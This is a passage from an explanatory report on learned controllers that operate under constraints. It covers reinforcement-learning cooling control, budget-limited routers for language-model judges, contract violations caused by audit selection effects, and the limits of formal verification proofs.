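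*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports that live experiments at two sites cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. The reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy used. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the policy was built so that its actions always stayed within set limits, but it could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within theirs.

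These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the evidence for them is stronger in one respect, because the experiments compared the learned controller with the alternative on live equipment. However, the experiments were two field tests, not a lasting deployment. Buildings are also harder to cool efficiently because demand changes as people come and go.

### Routers that break their limits in use

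Constraints also matter for routers that choose between AI models. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. Letting the judge reason at length helped most on mathematics and coding, but it used many more tokens and sometimes made judgments on other subjects worse. The paper's router decides when to allow reasoning. It maximises accuracy and uses a multiplier to keep the average cost within a budget.

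A router trained on past queries may exceed its budget when the mix of queries changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a robust version, called RACER, on a deliberately pessimistic mix. For the cost limit, it gives each query i a weight proportional to:

exp((cost of query i − average cost) / τ)

Suppose half of the queries cost 1 unit and half cost 5, for an average of 3. With τ = 4, the expensive half receives 73% of the weight, and the average rises to 3.9. A budget of 3.5 covers the ordinary average but not the pessimistic one, so the router has to allow reasoning less often. Zhang and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and cost when queries changed. Reweighting can't protect against a kind of query that is missing from the training data.

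Routers can break their limits even when the traffic stays the same. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that may decline to answer some queries. Each service contract set a maximum average loss on answered queries and a minimum share of queries to answer. The researchers audited candidate routers on one sample, chose the cheapest that met the contract, and then tested it on fresh queries from the same collection. This procedure found a router to deploy in 92% of cases, but 32% of the deployed routers broke the contract.

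One reason is that cheap routers tend to sit close to the limits. They use weaker models or answer fewer queries, so a small error in the audit can hide a violation. The other reason is that selecting from many candidates favors those that pass by luck. Suppose the limit is 30% wrong answers, and the true rate for each of 20 candidates is 31%. In an audit of 400 queries, each has about a one-in-three chance of getting 30% or fewer wrong. If the results were independent, at least one candidate would almost certainly pass. Testing candidates on the same queries makes their results related, which lowers this chance but does not eliminate it.

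A second audit on separate data helped less than one might expect. It cut the failure rate to 21%, but operators could then deploy a router in only 63% of cases. Requiring a margin worked better:

| Method | Cases with a deployable router | Deployed routers that broke the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes the audit | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Margin of 5 points | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Margin of 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
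| Margin of 15 points | 82.7% | 0.4% |
| MARC-P | 85.8% | 0.7% |

Hu, Zhan and colleagues propose MARC-P, which estimates the uncertainty in each candidate's audit results and requires a 5-point margin after allowing for it. It then picks the candidate with the largest margin among those that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest acceptable one. MARC-P costs more to run than the cheapest router. A plain margin of 10 to 15 points gave similar results, so the uncertainty estimate seems useful but not essential.

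The violations averaged about three percentage points, and in more than half of them the router missed only the minimum share of queries it had to answer. A router can reduce its errors by declining difficult queries, so a limit on errors needs a matching limit on refusals. The tests used stored model answers and drew the fresh queries at random. Live traffic changes over time, which could make failures more common.

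A controller's own choices can also make its risk estimates unreliable. A model may predict risk accurately across all recorded actions, but a controller that picks the most attractive ones will favour those whose risk the model underestimates. In FSPO, Hu and colleagues trained the risk model on the decisions the controller would make. This reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 10.8 to 5.3 percentage points when those decisions differed greatly from the recorded ones.

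### What formal proofs cover

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a given range. A test covers only the inputs that someone tries. Suppose a small learned policy reads CPU use u and the filled share of a queue q, both between 0 and 1, and changes the number of copies by:

6 × max(0, 2u − 1) + 4 × max(0, q − 0.5) − 2

If u is between 0.8 and 1, the first term is between 3.6 and 6. The second is between 0 and 2 for any queue. The result is therefore between 1.6 and 6, which proves that the policy always adds copies when CPU use is at least 80%.

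A neural network combines many such terms in layers. The calculated ranges tend to widen from one layer to the next, so this simple method may fail to prove a true property. More exact methods require much more computation.

The proof in the example covers only the policy's decision, so it does not show that the new copies will start or that latency will fall. It also assumes that the readings are correct and that nobody retrains the policy. Proving an outcome requires a model of the whole system, and the conclusion depends on that model. In a model where clients never resend requests, one could prove that a policy recovers from every surge, yet the real service could still collapse in a retry storm.

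The guarantees for the learned controllers in this section are similarly limited:

| System | What the proof establishes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| FSPO's budget check | At least one affordable sequence of actions remains | The cost of each action is fixed and known, and every action stays available |
| RACER | One best router exists, and training converges to it | Some router meets the budget, and the objective includes a bonus for varied choices |
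| MARC-S, a stricter version of MARC-P | The selected router meets its contract with a chosen level of confidence | The audit is large and represents future queries |

RACER's proof concerns training, so it does not guarantee that live costs will stay within the budget. FSPO's proof covers resources but not the stability of the training job. In one experiment, using all of FSPO's safeguards reduced the share of runs that broke a stability rule from 18.1% to 8.3%.
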